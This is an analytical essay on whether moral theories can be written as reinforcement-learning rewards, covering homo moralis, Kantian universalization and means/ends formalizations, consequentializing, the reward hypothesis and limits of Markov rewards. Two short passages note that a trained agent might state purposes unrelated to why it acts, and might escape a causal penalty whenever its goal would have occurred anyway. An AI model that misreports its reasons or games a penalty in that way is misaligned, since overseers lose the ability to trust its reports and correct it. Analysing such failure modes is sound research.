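Universalization would let designers derive rules instead of listing them. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull proposed a formula in 2013 for a person who cares partly about this. They named this person *homo moralis*, in contrast to the self-interested *homo economicus* of economic theory. Let π(x, y) be the agent's own payoff when it does x and the other player does y. The agent maximizes

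U = (1 − κ)·π(x, y) + κ·π(x, x)

The first term is what the agent actually gets. The second is what it would get if the other player acted the same way. The number κ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the second term.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3, and defecting is worth 4(1 − κ) + κ, or 4 − 3κ. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 3κ and defecting is worth 1. In both cases, cooperating is worth more when κ is above 1/3. With the payoffs in the 2023 game study (4, 3, 2 and 1), the threshold is 1/2, so an agent with a κ of 0.4 would cooperate in the first game and defect in the second.

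Unlike the utilitarian sum, this formula uses only the agent's own payoff, so it needs no common unit for different people. Multiplying either player's payoffs by ten does not change the threshold. However, it must be clear what it would mean for the other player to do "the same", and a lender cannot do the same as a borrower. A common solution is to imagine that each player is equally likely to be in either role and to compare strategies that specify what to do in both.

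Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used this approach to train GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on the formula with κ = 0.5. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. A strategy consists of a first move, a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection. For each of 400 sets of payoffs, they calculated the best strategy under the formula, assuming that the other player cooperates about as often as people do in experiments. They trained the model to reproduce these answers, along with step-by-step reasoning. This is supervised learning, whereas reinforcement learning would use the formula to score the model's own choices.

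To check the result, Lu and colleagues estimated the value of κ that best fitted the model's choices in three kinds of game. The estimate rose from 0.05 before training to 0.41 after it. Telling the untrained model to balance self-interest with Kantian concerns did not produce stable behavior. Lu and colleagues stress that the estimate only summarizes choices. It is also rough, since a second model that they trained to be purely selfish had an estimate of 0.17 instead of 0. The moral model's choices also fitted a fairly strong dislike of earning more than the other player, which the formula does not include.

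One set of payoffs shows how far the formula can depart from ordinary ideas of duty. Mutual cooperation gives each player 45, mutual defection gives each 15, and a player who defects on a cooperator gets 90 and leaves the cooperator with 10. If both players cooperate when they move first and defect when the other has just cooperated, the first mover gets 10 and the second gets 90. Each player is equally likely to move second, so this strategy averages 50 for each, more than the 45 from mutual cooperation. With these payoffs, the moral model returned a first mover's cooperation in only 32% of sessions, while it did so in every session with the other five sets of payoffs tested.

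Lu and colleagues describe defection in this case as justified under Kantian reasoning, whereas Tennant and colleagues, who also cite Kant, penalize their Deontological agent for defecting against someone who has just cooperated. Such a betrayal would probably fail Kant's own test. If everyone exploited those who moved first, sensible people would stop cooperating first, and the exploiter would have no one left to exploit. The formula does not capture this problem because it universalizes the whole strategy, including the instruction to cooperate when moving first.

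Lu and colleagues also had pairs of models set prices as rival firms. A firm that considers what it would earn if its rival charged the same price has a reason to charge more. With their demand formula and κ = 0.5, the equilibrium price for a single round works out to about 1.71, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.93. But in three runs of 300 rounds, pairs of moral models tended to charge less than the other matched pairs, and they often charged slightly less than 1.47 when the prompt encouraged competition. They were therefore not applying the formula containing κ to this market. Their lower prices benefit customers, whose welfare that formula leaves out.

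### Why this resembles rule utilitarianism

When both players in a symmetric game do the same thing, each one's expected payoff is half the total. The second term of the *homo moralis* formula is therefore half the total payoff that would result if everyone adopted the strategy. At κ = 1, the agent picks the strategy whose universal adoption would produce the largest total, which is rule utilitarianism if payoffs measure welfare. Lu and colleagues explain one of the formula's recommendations this way, saying that the alternative would lower joint welfare if everyone chose it.

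People often reason like this too. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) asked participants about a lake where twenty vacationers fish and a powerful new hook comes on the market. The hook does no harm if fewer than three people use it, but the fish population collapses if more than seven do. One man wants to use the hook, and participants learn that the others who are interested will not use it. His hook alone would do no damage, so a reward for total welfare would favor using it.

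Levine and colleagues' model instead compares the total utility if nobody acts, U(0), with the total utility if everyone who is interested acts, U(n). The probability that a person judges the act acceptable is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β))

where τ measures how strongly the difference affects the judgment and β is a general leaning towards approval or disapproval. If seven people can safely use the hook and only three are interested, the model predicts approval. If ten are interested, it predicts disapproval of even the first user.

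Counting only interested people answers the old objection that universalization would make it wrong to be a dentist, because society would collapse if everyone became one. Levine and colleagues suggest that people ask what would happen if everyone *felt free* to do something, and few people want to be dentists even though they are free to be. In a separate study of similar problems, participants accepted "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" as a convincing explanation of why the act was wrong in 77% of responses, but accepted that it had harmed someone in only 20%. The universalization model fitted the judgments of both adults and children.

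This is good evidence that people universalize in threshold problems, which Levine and colleagues chose because rival theories make different predictions about them. The model compares total utilities, so the findings are not evidence that people reason as Kant did. Levine and colleagues trace the idea of universalizing to rule utilitarians as well as to Kant. A later review, *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, interprets the same findings as evidence that people reason about what everyone could agree to.

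### Testing for a contradiction

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, presents a logic for applying Kant's own test without scoring outcomes. In his main example, Karli wants to get money for travel by falsely promising to repay her friend Jan. The universal version of her maxim is that everyone who wants travel money makes such a promise to someone. Olson then adds three facts:

- Someone other than Karli wants travel money.
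- A promise to repay brings in money only if the lender believes it.
- Lenders believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

In the universalized world, somebody makes a false promise, so lenders stop believing promises and nobody can get money by making one. Karli wills that her promise will fail when she wills that world, but she also wills that it will work when she wills her own maxim. The logic derives a contradiction and classifies the maxim as forbidden.

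This follows the *practical* interpretation of Kant's test, on which a maxim fails if the act would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone adopted the maxim. On the rival *logical* interpretation, a maxim fails only if the act itself would become inconceivable. That works for promises, which depend on a shared practice, but not for murder, which people could commit in any world. The practical interpretation also works for murder. If Karli kills a rival to get a job and keep it securely, her plan fails in a world where everyone who wants the job does the same, because somebody would kill her.

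A designer could turn the logic into a reward by giving −ξ for any maxim that leads to a contradiction and 0 for any other. This reward would differ from one based on the results of everyone adopting the maxim. If borrowing had ruined a town and everyone there would be better off without lending, universal false promising would have good results because it would end lending, and the results-based reward would favor it. The maxim would still lead to a contradiction, because the borrower wants a loan that nobody would give. Conversely, if everyone heats their home with coal, many people may suffer decades later, but each home still gets warm. The maxim doesn't defeat its own purpose, so it passes at least this part of Kant's test.

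Computer scientists hoped early on that Kant's test would suit machines because it seemed purely formal. In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, Powers (2006) considered three versions of it. A machine could deduce verdicts from facts by checking for simple consistency, use a logic in which new information can overturn earlier conclusions, or check how well a maxim fits with its other commitments, much as people revise their beliefs. A related paper, *Deontological Machine Ethics*, warns that a bare consistency test might forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. Olson's proof avoids that problem only because of the facts he supplies. One of them is too strong, since banks lend money knowing that some borrowers lie. Olson accepts that the logic will eventually need words like "most" and "few" as well as "all" and "some".

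His treatment of helping others has a different weakness. Karli's maxim is to never help anyone, so that she has time for leisure. If everyone did this, nobody would help her, and Olson assumes that no one can stay alive without some help. She must be alive to will anything, so a contradiction follows in the logic, and he reasonably takes it to imply a duty to help someone at some point. But his definition of obligation keeps the original purpose, so strictly the duty that follows is to help someone *in order to have time for leisure*, which is clearly not what Kant had in mind.

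The logic does not solve the problem of how to word the maxim either. Olson notes that the maxim behind Karli's murder may pass if we describe the murder, accurately, as destroying a collection of cells. The same problem can arise in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose an agent defects because the other player has just defected. This move fits both the principle "defect", which leads to mutual defection and a payoff of 1 each per round if everyone adopts it, and the principle "cooperate at first, then defect only after the other player defects", which leads to unbroken cooperation and a payoff of 3 each.

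Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims so that nobody can tailor a maxim to get a convenient verdict. This also rules out many legitimate distinctions, such as the one between breaking a promise on a whim and breaking it in an emergency. He concludes that choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgment.

Reinforcement learning makes this harder because a policy has no stated purpose. The designers can write the maxim themselves, but then they make most of the moral decision. They could instead have the agent declare a purpose with each action, but training would then favor any declaration that passes the test, even if it is unrelated to why the agent acts.

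### Using people as means

The formula of humanity also depends on purposes, but it raises a more concrete question about how an act achieves them. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, answer it with a causal model. The model lists the available actions, their possible consequences, what causes what, which consequences are the agent's goals, and whom each event affects for better or worse. They then define three terms:

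- An action treats a person *as an end* if at least one of its goals affects that person positively and none affects them negatively.
- An action treats a person *as a means* if something that affects the person, either the action itself or one of its effects, helps to cause a goal.
- An action is *permissible* if everyone it treats as a means is also someone it treats as an end.

Lindner and Bentzen use these definitions to approve or reject actions and do not train an agent. The obvious translation into a reward is

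R = −ξ × (number of people the action treats as a means but not as an end)

The reward needs a causal model because it can't be calculated from a record of what happened alone. In the trolley problem, an agent can divert a runaway tram from a track with five people on it to a track with one. In a well-known variant, the agent can save the five only by pushing someone into the tram's path. Five people live and one dies in both cases, so a reward based on the number of deaths would be the same for both. Telling them apart requires asking what would have happened if the one person had somehow survived. In the first case the five would still be safe, so the death was a side effect, but in the variant the tram would have hit the five.

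Lindner and Bentzen also offer a stricter definition, on which an action treats a person as a means if any of its direct consequences affects them. This forbids diverting the tram too. They leave the choice between the definitions to the person building the model. Both definitions use a simple test of causation: the effect would not have happened without the cause. The test fails when an outcome has two sufficient causes. If someone shoots a man who is already dying of poison, the shot does not count as a cause of his death. An agent trained with this reward could therefore escape the penalty whenever its goal would have come about anyway.

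In another of Lindner and Bentzen's examples, Bob gives Alice flowers only because Celia will be happy to see Alice happy. Everyone benefits, so a utilitarian reward would favor the gift. Their definitions forbid it because Bob uses Alice's happiness as a means, but it is not one of his goals. If he also wants Alice to be happy, the gift becomes permissible. The definitions capture something in Kant that no reward based on outcomes can, but they are very demanding. Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge that a passenger must make the taxi driver's earnings one of her goals, and that a person defending himself against an attacker must want the attacker to stay out of jail.

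These odd results arise because the definitions replace consent with benefit. *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (2023) gives the more conventional explanation that a false promise is wrong because it deceives someone and forces them into a situation they have not agreed to. Under Lindner and Bentzen's definitions, a surgeon who takes a kidney from a willing donor solely to save a stranger treats the donor as a means and not as an end, even though the donor agreed. Under the same definitions, a care robot that lies to a patient to cheer her up treats her as an end, because its goal benefits her. Kant would object to this lie as he does to the borrower's.

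Lindner and Bentzen test their definitions on Kant's own examples. The definitions forbid the false promise because the borrower's goal of keeping the money harms the lender. They also forbid suicide to escape pain, but only because the model does not count relief from pain as a goal that benefits the person. They permit someone to let a stranger drown, because that person does not use the stranger at all. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a principle that, among permissible actions, the agent should choose one whose goals benefit the most people. This gives the right answer for the drowning stranger, but it removes the latitude Kant allows in helping others and brings back a count of the people who benefit. Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge that they cannot represent Kant's duty to develop one's talents, and say they aim for a useful principle for machines, not a correct interpretation of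 Kant.

The definitions assume that an action's goals are known, and in reinforcement learning the designers largely determine them by choosing the reward function before the agent acts. If an agent earns reward only when Celia smiles, Alice's happiness can only be a means to that reward. If it also earns reward when Alice smiles, it treats her as an end under Lindner and Bentzen's definition.

### Acting for a reward and acting from duty

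A Kantian could reject all these encodings for the same reason. In the *Groundwork*, Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges every customer the same fair price because honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper does what duty requires but not *from* duty, so his honesty has no moral worth. An agent that keeps its promises to earn reward or avoid a penalty seems to be in the same position, since it would lie if lying earned a larger reward.

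The usual reply is that reward shapes an agent's policy without being the agent's motive. In policy-based training, reward changes the agent's parameters, and after training the agent can run without receiving any reward. Similarly, when parents praise a child for telling the truth, we don't conclude that she tells the truth for praise as an adult. The reply is less convincing for Q-learning, in which the agent chooses each action by comparing estimates of future reward, though a table of such estimates is not obviously a desire for anything.

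The reply is right that how a disposition came about does not determine what the agent acts for now. But it shows only that training with rewards does not rule out acting from duty. To meet Kant's standard, the agent would have to recognize a moral law and act because of it, which is much more than lacking a bad motive. *Coleman's Kantian Computers*, which examines an argument that computers could be moral persons, attributes to Kant the view that acting from the moral law, and not merely in accord with it, makes someone a moral person. White, in *Autonomous Reboot*, discusses a related challenge from the philosopher Ryan Tonkens. A Kantian machine would have to be rational and free, yet engineers want one that is perfectly ethical, and it is hard to see how designers could guarantee the choices of a free agent.

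Behavior can provide some evidence about motives. If the shopkeeper overcharges a tourist who will never return, we learn that his honesty depended on his reputation. Researchers can test an agent similarly by placing it in situations where following a rule no longer benefits it. However, passing this test does not show that the agent acts from duty, because a fixed habit of honesty would produce the same choices. An explanation in Kantian terms would not show this either. Lu and colleagues trained their model to write out its reasoning along with its answers, so the reasoning is as much a product of training as the choices are.

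Kant thought people face the same uncertainty about themselves. He wrote that experience can never show with certainty that even one act was done purely from duty, because a hidden self-interested motive may have influenced it.

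## Whether every moral theory can be written as a reward

Each encoding described so far leaves out part of the theory behind it. A better formula might capture some of what is missing, but there may be parts that no reward function can express. Philosophers have long disputed whether one can restate every moral theory as an instruction to bring about the best outcome. Computer scientists have more recently proved theorems about which goals a reward can express.

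### Counting the act as part of the outcome

Philosophers call such a restatement *consequentializing*. James Dreier gave a recipe for it in 1993, which Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes. One takes whatever features of an act the theory considers relevant and builds them into the act's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, an entry by Douglas Portmore, describes a general version that amounts to this argument:

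1. The outcome of an act is everything that would be the case if someone performed it, including the fact that they performed it.
2. In any situation, a moral theory permits some of the available acts and forbids the others.
3. One can therefore rank the outcomes of the permitted acts above the outcomes of the forbidden ones.
4. Consequentialism permits an act exactly when no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome.
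5. So consequentialism, combined with this ranking, permits exactly the acts that the original theory permits.

"Outcome" has a much broader meaning in the first premise than in a consequence-based reward. If Abe breaks a promise and nobody is worse off, the outcome in this broader sense still includes the broken promise.

The ranking may also have to differ from person to person. Most people think Abe should not break his promise even if that would stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. But if broken promises are equally bad whoever breaks them, two are worse than one, and Abe should break his. Consequentializers usually respond that Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should rank his own breach as worse than two breaches by others, though a bystander should not. A reward function can easily reflect this by penalizing Abe only for his own breaches. With a penalty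 of 5 for each, he gets −5 for breaking his promise and 0 for keeping it. If the penalty applied to every promise that anyone breaks, he would get −5 for breaking his and −10 for keeping it. Tennant and colleagues' Deontological agent loses reward only for its own defections.

The argument translates directly into a reward function. Suppose that what a theory permits depends only on the current state, and that the theory permits at least one action in every state. Then let

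R(s, a) = 0 if the theory permits action a in state s

R(s, a) = −1 if the theory forbids it

A policy that always picks permitted actions has a return of 0, and a policy with any chance of picking a forbidden one has a lower return. For any γ between 0 and 1, the optimal policies are therefore exactly those that never pick an action the theory forbids.

Critics call rankings of this kind a gimmick, because consequentializers construct them from the verdicts that the rankings are supposed to produce. This reward is also constructed from a theory's verdicts, so designers can write it only if they already know which actions the theory permits in every state. Working that out is most of the task. A reward for total welfare is more useful in this respect, because it can produce verdicts that nobody has listed in advance. Still, the construction shows that a very wide range of theories can guide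 an agent through reward. Any exception must violate one of the construction's two assumptions, either by sometimes forbidding every available action or by making the verdict depend on more than the current state.

### Brown's three conditions

Brown objects that consequentialism would be empty if it could absorb every moral theory. He takes its core to be that there is exactly one ranking of possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things might be, and that an act is right exactly when its world ranks highest among those available. He proves that this is equivalent to three conditions together:

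- *Agent neutrality*: if two people can choose among the same worlds, the same choices are right for both.
- *No moral dilemmas*: in every situation, at least one choice is right.
- *Dominance*: if x is right and y is wrong in one situation where both are available, y is not right in any other situation where x is available.

The rule that Abe must keep his own promise violates agent neutrality. Brown considers the reply that each person could have their own ranking, as part of one big ranking of world-and-person pairs. However, how Abe's position in one world compares with Bert's in another never affects what either should do. Many different big rankings therefore fit the same verdicts, and no single thing is "the good" that everyone should maximize. This is a reasonable point about what counts as consequentialism, but it does not affect a designer who is writing a reward for one agent.

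Brown's example of a theory that violates dominance is *satisficing utilitarianism*, which permits any act that produces at least 80% of the welfare of the best alternative. If the options are worth 120, 100 and 80, the cutoff is 96, so the option worth 100 is right and the option worth 80 is wrong. If the options are worth 100, 80 and 60, the cutoff is 80, so the options worth 100 and 80 are both right. No fixed ranking of worlds gives both results. A reward function can give both if the state includes the list of options, because the option worth 80 can then earn −1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Training an agent with rewards therefore does not make it a consequentialist in Brown's sense.

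Moral dilemmas are harder to represent as rewards. A theory that absolutely forbids breaking promises implies that someone who has made two incompatible promises does wrong whatever they do. Some consequentializers suggest a circular ranking for such cases, with A above B, B above C, and C above A, so that every option ranks below another. Rewards are numbers, which cannot be ranked in a circle, so in a finite environment at least one action is always optimal.

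Designers can at least penalize every action in a dilemma, but this changes what the agent does beforehand. Suppose a delivery robot has promised parcels to Ann today and to Bob and Carl tomorrow, but delivering Ann's would leave it without enough charge to deliver the other two. With a penalty of 5 per broken promise and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, delivering Ann's parcel gives a return of −9 and not delivering it gives −5, so the robot breaks its promise to Ann. Some deontologists think it wrong to break a promise even to avoid breaking more of one's own promises later. If the designers drop the penalty for promises the robot can no longer keep, it delivers Ann's parcel, but it also has no reason to avoid promising more than it can deliver.

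Brown himself doubts that real dilemmas exist, and he counts it in consequentialism's favor that it rules them out.

### The reward hypothesis

A reward of 0 or −1 reproduces what a theory permits and forbids, but it scores all permitted policies equally. Under most theories, some permitted acts are better than others, some wrongs are worse than others, and some risks are worth taking.

According to the *reward hypothesis*, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed, every goal or purpose amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number received over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what a goal must be like for this to be true. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between *prospects*, which are probability distributions over histories. A history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. They then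 state five axioms:

- *Completeness*: of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: mixing A and B in the same proportion with a third prospect C does not change which of them is better.
- *Continuity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
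- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on t.

The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory. They guarantee that a number u(h) can represent the value of each history h. A reward then always exists, because one can define the reward for a new step as the value of the history with that step minus its value without it. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. Bowling and colleagues prove that the fifth axiom is exactly what has to be added to make the reward Markov. All five hold if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) such that

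u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

where t·h is the history that begins with step t and continues with h. The discount can vary from step to step, so the result covers more than the usual fixed γ.

Some moral views reject one of the first four axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis cannot encode goals that involve incomparable values. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as possible examples. Someone may think that a just sentence is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to a merciful one. A designer who writes a reward function has to rank one above the other or treat them as exactly equal.

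Absolute prohibitions conflict with continuity. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017), S. Andrew Schroeder says that a consequentializer can restate an absolute ban on lying roughly as the claim that each person should give infinite disvalue to their own lies. Suppose A is helping someone honestly, B is honestly doing nothing, and C is lying. Under the ban, a gamble between A and C is worse than B if it carries even a one-in-a-billion chance of C. With no chance of C, the gamble is the same as A, which is better than B. Continuity requires some gamble between A and C to be exactly as good as B, but none is, so no ordinary reward can represent the whole ranking. Designers who want to preserve that ranking can use constrained or lexicographic methods, which keep the prohibition separate from the good to be done.

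### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three ways to specify the behavior a designer wants: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies from better to worse, or an ordering of *trajectories*, the sequences of states and actions an agent might go through. A moral theory that only classes behavior as permitted or forbidden corresponds to a set of acceptable policies, and one that ranks some behavior as worse than other behavior corresponds to an ordering. Abel and colleagues prove that each of the three methods can specify tasks that no Markov reward can express.

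In one of their examples, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, no matter which, so four policies are acceptable. The state is the agent's position. Suppose the agent may start in either of two neighboring cells, A on the left and B on the right. If always moving left and always moving right both have the highest possible return from either cell, then left and right are both optimal moves in A and in B. Any policy that makes an optimal move in every cell is itself optimal, so moving right in A and left in B is also optimal, even though an agent that does this goes back and forth forever.

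Giving the four acceptable policies different returns does not help. The one with the lowest return is not optimal, so there is at least one cell where changing its move does not lower its return. The changed policy does at least as well as an acceptable one but no longer always moves in the same direction.

A reward cannot always express a demand for equal treatment. Suppose an official may be strict or lenient about late applications but must treat Ann and Bob alike. If the state includes only whose application is being decided, the returns of the two fair policies add up to the same total as the returns of the two unfair ones, so no reward can make both fair policies better than both unfair ones.

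To estimate how often a task has no matching reward, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly all of these environments, some of the sets had no matching reward. Sets were less likely to have one when their policies were less alike. Random sets of policies are not moral theories, so these figures do not show how often a moral rule would lack a matching reward. If the environment is finite and fully known, designers can check a particular rule with an efficient algorithm from the same paper, which either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

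They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. This matters for ethics because moral theories are supposed to apply everywhere, and a designer would normally like to write the reward once.

### Remembering a promise

Promises show both how a Markov reward fails and how designers can repair it. Suppose a robot can promise at noon to deliver a parcel at six, or make no promise. At six, it either delivers the parcel or does not. The only rule is that it must deliver if it promised to. If the state contains only the time of day, the robot has four possible policies, and the rule allows three of them.

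For all three to be optimal, the two policies without a promise must have the same return, so delivering and not delivering must earn the same reward at six. Breaking a promise then has the same return as keeping it. A designer could instead accept a reward that only ranks the forbidden policy last, such as one that gives 1 for not promising and 1 for delivering. The table compares this reward with one that uses memory, for γ = 0.9.

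| At noon | At six | Allowed? | Return without memory | Return with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises | Delivers | Yes | 0.9 | 0 |
| Promises | Does not deliver | No | 0 | −4.5 |
| Does not promise | Delivers | Yes | 1.9 | 0 |
| Does not promise | Does not deliver | Yes | 1 | 0 |

Without memory, the forbidden policy does come last, but the robot's best policy is to refuse to promise anything and deliver the parcel anyway, so it never has a promise to break.

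If the robot should also save its battery when it has promised nothing, no reward that ignores earlier steps can rank the policies correctly. Delivering would have to earn more than not delivering if the robot had made a promise, and less if it hadn't. Temporal γ-indifference rules out this reversal, in which an earlier step changes which later step is better.

The designers can fix this by adding a *memory variable* to the state, here a bit that switches from 0 to 1 when the robot makes the promise. They can then give −5 for failing to deliver when the bit is 1, and 0 in all other cases. The three allowed policies now tie at 0, as the rule requires. The same method works for the other examples. An agent that remembers its last direction can lose 1 whenever it turns, and an official who remembers how Ann fared can lose 1 for treating Bob differently. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification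 Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an ordering of policies that a Markov reward cannot produce but a *reward machine* can. A reward machine uses a finite number of internal states to track relevant events and bases the reward on them.

Adding memory creates three problems. The agent must be able to observe the added variable, or it will receive different rewards in situations it cannot tell apart. The number of states also grows quickly. Recording whether each of ten promises is outstanding multiplies the number of states by 1,024. Recording whether each is absent or due in one to seven days multiplies it by 8¹⁰, or about a billion. Finally, designers have to decide what to record. Whether a promise still binds can depend on whether Ann has released the robot from it, whether she deceived the robot to get it, and many other facts that a single bit leaves out.

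### What memory does not repair

Memory cannot help when the relevant difference between policies never appears in any history. In another example from Abel and colleagues, the only acceptable policy takes a particular action in a state that the agent never reaches. A policy that differs only in that state has the same return, because the two never behave differently. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that policies with the same histories are equally good.

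That assumption is natural for a theory about acts, but less so for one about character or, like Kant's, about the principles on which people act. A shopkeeper who would cheat a passing tourist has a bad principle even if no tourist ever comes. Designers can make that state reachable by including tourists in training, but they cannot include every situation that might reveal a bad principle.

Memory is only a partial remedy for theories in which chance itself matters. Diamond objected to Harsanyi that tossing a coin to decide whether Ann or Bob gets an indivisible good can be fairer than simply giving it to Ann. If the robot tosses a real coin, the toss is part of the history and can earn a reward. If the robot chooses at random internally and Ann gets the good, the history is the same as if the robot had favored her. The return from choosing at random is the average of the returns from giving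 the good to Ann and giving it to Bob, so it can never be higher than both.

Limits on overall risk raise a similar problem. Suppose a care robot should do the most good it can while keeping the risk of injury at or below 10%. A safe plan with a benefit of 5 is then better than a plan with a benefit of 9 and a 15% risk. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the robot carries out its plan or does nothing. The risky plan's overall risk falls to 7.5%, which is within the limit, and its expected benefit of 4.5 exceeds the safe plan's 2.5. This reversal of preference violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example of the same kind. Having the robot remember the past does not help, because the rule limits risk across all possible histories. A limit on the risk of each plan when the robot starts it would avoid the problem, because that risk depends only on the current state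 and action.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study three broad classes of task. *Multi-objective* tasks involve several totals, as when an agent should help whichever patient has the worst year. *Risk-sensitive* tasks depend on how widely results vary as well as on their average. *Modal* tasks concern what could happen as well as what does, such as keeping a patient able to refuse treatment. Skalse and Abate find that a single Markov reward cannot express most tasks in each class. "Most" refers to all mathematically possible tasks, so the finding does not estimate how many moral principles cannot be written as such a reward.

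Extra information in the state solves some of these problems. In a risk-sensitive example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent gets 0 or 1 by luck and then chooses to add 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation enough, it should add 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so that the total is always 1. A Markov reward can express this once the state includes the earlier result. In a known environment, designers can also turn a modal rule into an ordinary one. If a robot must never leave a patient locked in, they can work out which combinations of locked doors would trap someone and penalize those states. But the list would be wrong in a building with different locks, so each building would need its own reward.

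Designers could also use several rewards instead of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several Markov rewards together can characterize any set of deterministic policies, including the set of four policies that each always move in one direction. As Bowling and colleagues note, the resulting preferences violate at least one of the five axioms. Someone who believes in incomparable values or absolute prohibitions already rejects an axiom and may not object to this.

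### The same verdicts for different reasons

A reward can match a moral theory's verdict on every act and still leave out the theory's reasons for those verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the view that acts are right if they accord with God's will, and that God wills people to follow the Ten Commandments. A consequentialist can reach all the same verdicts by ranking outcomes in which the agent breaks a commandment below those in which the agent does not. Lying would then be wrong because its outcome ranks lower, whereas on the religious view it is wrong because God forbids it.

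Conversely, one can turn utilitarianism into a form of Kantianism by claiming that an act properly respects humanity exactly when it maximizes happiness. Being able to consequentialize Kant's theory is therefore no evidence that Kant was a consequentialist, and one cannot tell from a table of rewards which theory its designers had in mind.

Dreier thinks little is lost. He argues that two theories with the same verdicts in every possible case are the same theory in different notation, much as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. However, W. D. Ross argued in 1939 that a broken promise is bad only because breaking it is wrong. If Ross is right, the badness cannot explain the wrongness, and the consequentialized theory requires that it does. Christopher Howard describes a mafia that will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. According to the consequentialized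 theory, you should refuse because you ought to prefer outcomes in which you do not kill. Howard finds this self-indulgent, because he thinks the reason to refuse is the value of the person you would be killing. Portmore answers that the person's value may be what explains the preference. A reward function that penalizes killing is compatible with both accounts.

Reasons matter in practice when an agent has to explain itself or handle a case its designers did not foresee. Knoks and Slavkovik, in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, distinguish overall verdicts from the considerations that contribute to them. In their main example, you have promised to meet a friend for dinner but can save a drowning child instead. Saving the child is clearly right overall, but the promise is still a reason to go to dinner, and it explains why you owe your friend an apology.

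If a designer values the rescue at 100 and the broken promise at −5, the reward for saving the child is 95, the same as for a rescue worth 95 that breaks no promise. The agent cannot tell from this number that it should apologize. Designers could record the two terms separately, but Knoks and Slavkovik also worry that reasons differ in kind and may not be amounts that one can always add. They recommend approaches that explain overall verdicts by the reasons behind them.

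The master's thesis *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) proposes an agent of this kind. A robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People on the bridge can fall into the water, either on their own or because the robot bumps into them. The robot has a separate reasoning unit with rules such as "if someone is in the water, rescue them" and "if someone is on the bridge, do not push them off". These are *default* rules, which hold unless a rule with higher priority overrides them. The unit checks which rules apply and derives the robot's current obligations. The design enforces prohibitions through *shielding*, which blocks forbidden actions before the robot can take them. The robot uses ordinary reinforcement learning to learn how to carry out tasks such as rescuing people.

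The robot learns its rules from feedback. If it passes a drowning person, a "moral judge" tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds the corresponding rule. It can learn priorities between rules the same way. Dargasz reports that a prototype learned such rules in simulated bridge worlds and acted on them, though she also found limitations in the design. Because the judge in these tests was a rule-based program, the results are evidence that the robot can recover rules someone has already written down, but little evidence of how it would handle human judges who disagree or change their minds.

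A reward function can produce any behavior that this architecture can. Once the rules and priorities are fixed, a reward of 0 for the actions they permit and −1 for all others would have the same effect, as long as the state includes the relevant facts and some action is always permitted. The architecture's advantage is that people can read its rules and correct them one at a time. Dargasz suggests, for instance, that a robot is arguably reasoning soundly if it prioritizes rescue and pushes someone off the bridge to reach a drowning person. Many deontologists would strongly disagree, and they could identify the exact priority they would reverse.

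## Penalties, constraints and the size of a moral cost

If an agent's only rewards are 0 for permitted actions and −1 for forbidden ones, the size of the penalty does not matter, because the agent gains nothing by breaking a rule. But most agents also have a task, and once the task reward and the penalty are added together, the agent can trade one for the other. Deontologists usually mean something stricter by a prohibition. The philosopher Robert Nozick called it a *side constraint*, a limit on how one may pursue one's goals rather than another goal to weigh against them.

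### A penalty is a price

Suppose an agent plays the iterated prisoner's dilemma against a player who always cooperates. The agent receives its own payoff but loses ξ whenever it defects on a player who cooperated on the previous move. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating earns 3 per round and defecting earns 4 − ξ, so the agent cooperates only if ξ is above 1. If the payoff for defecting on a cooperator rises from 4 to 10, ξ must be above 7. At ξ = 5, the agent never defects in the first game and always defects in the second, although the duty not to defect on a cooperator is the same in both. Tennant and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2023 study by leaving the agent's own payoff out of the Deontological reward.

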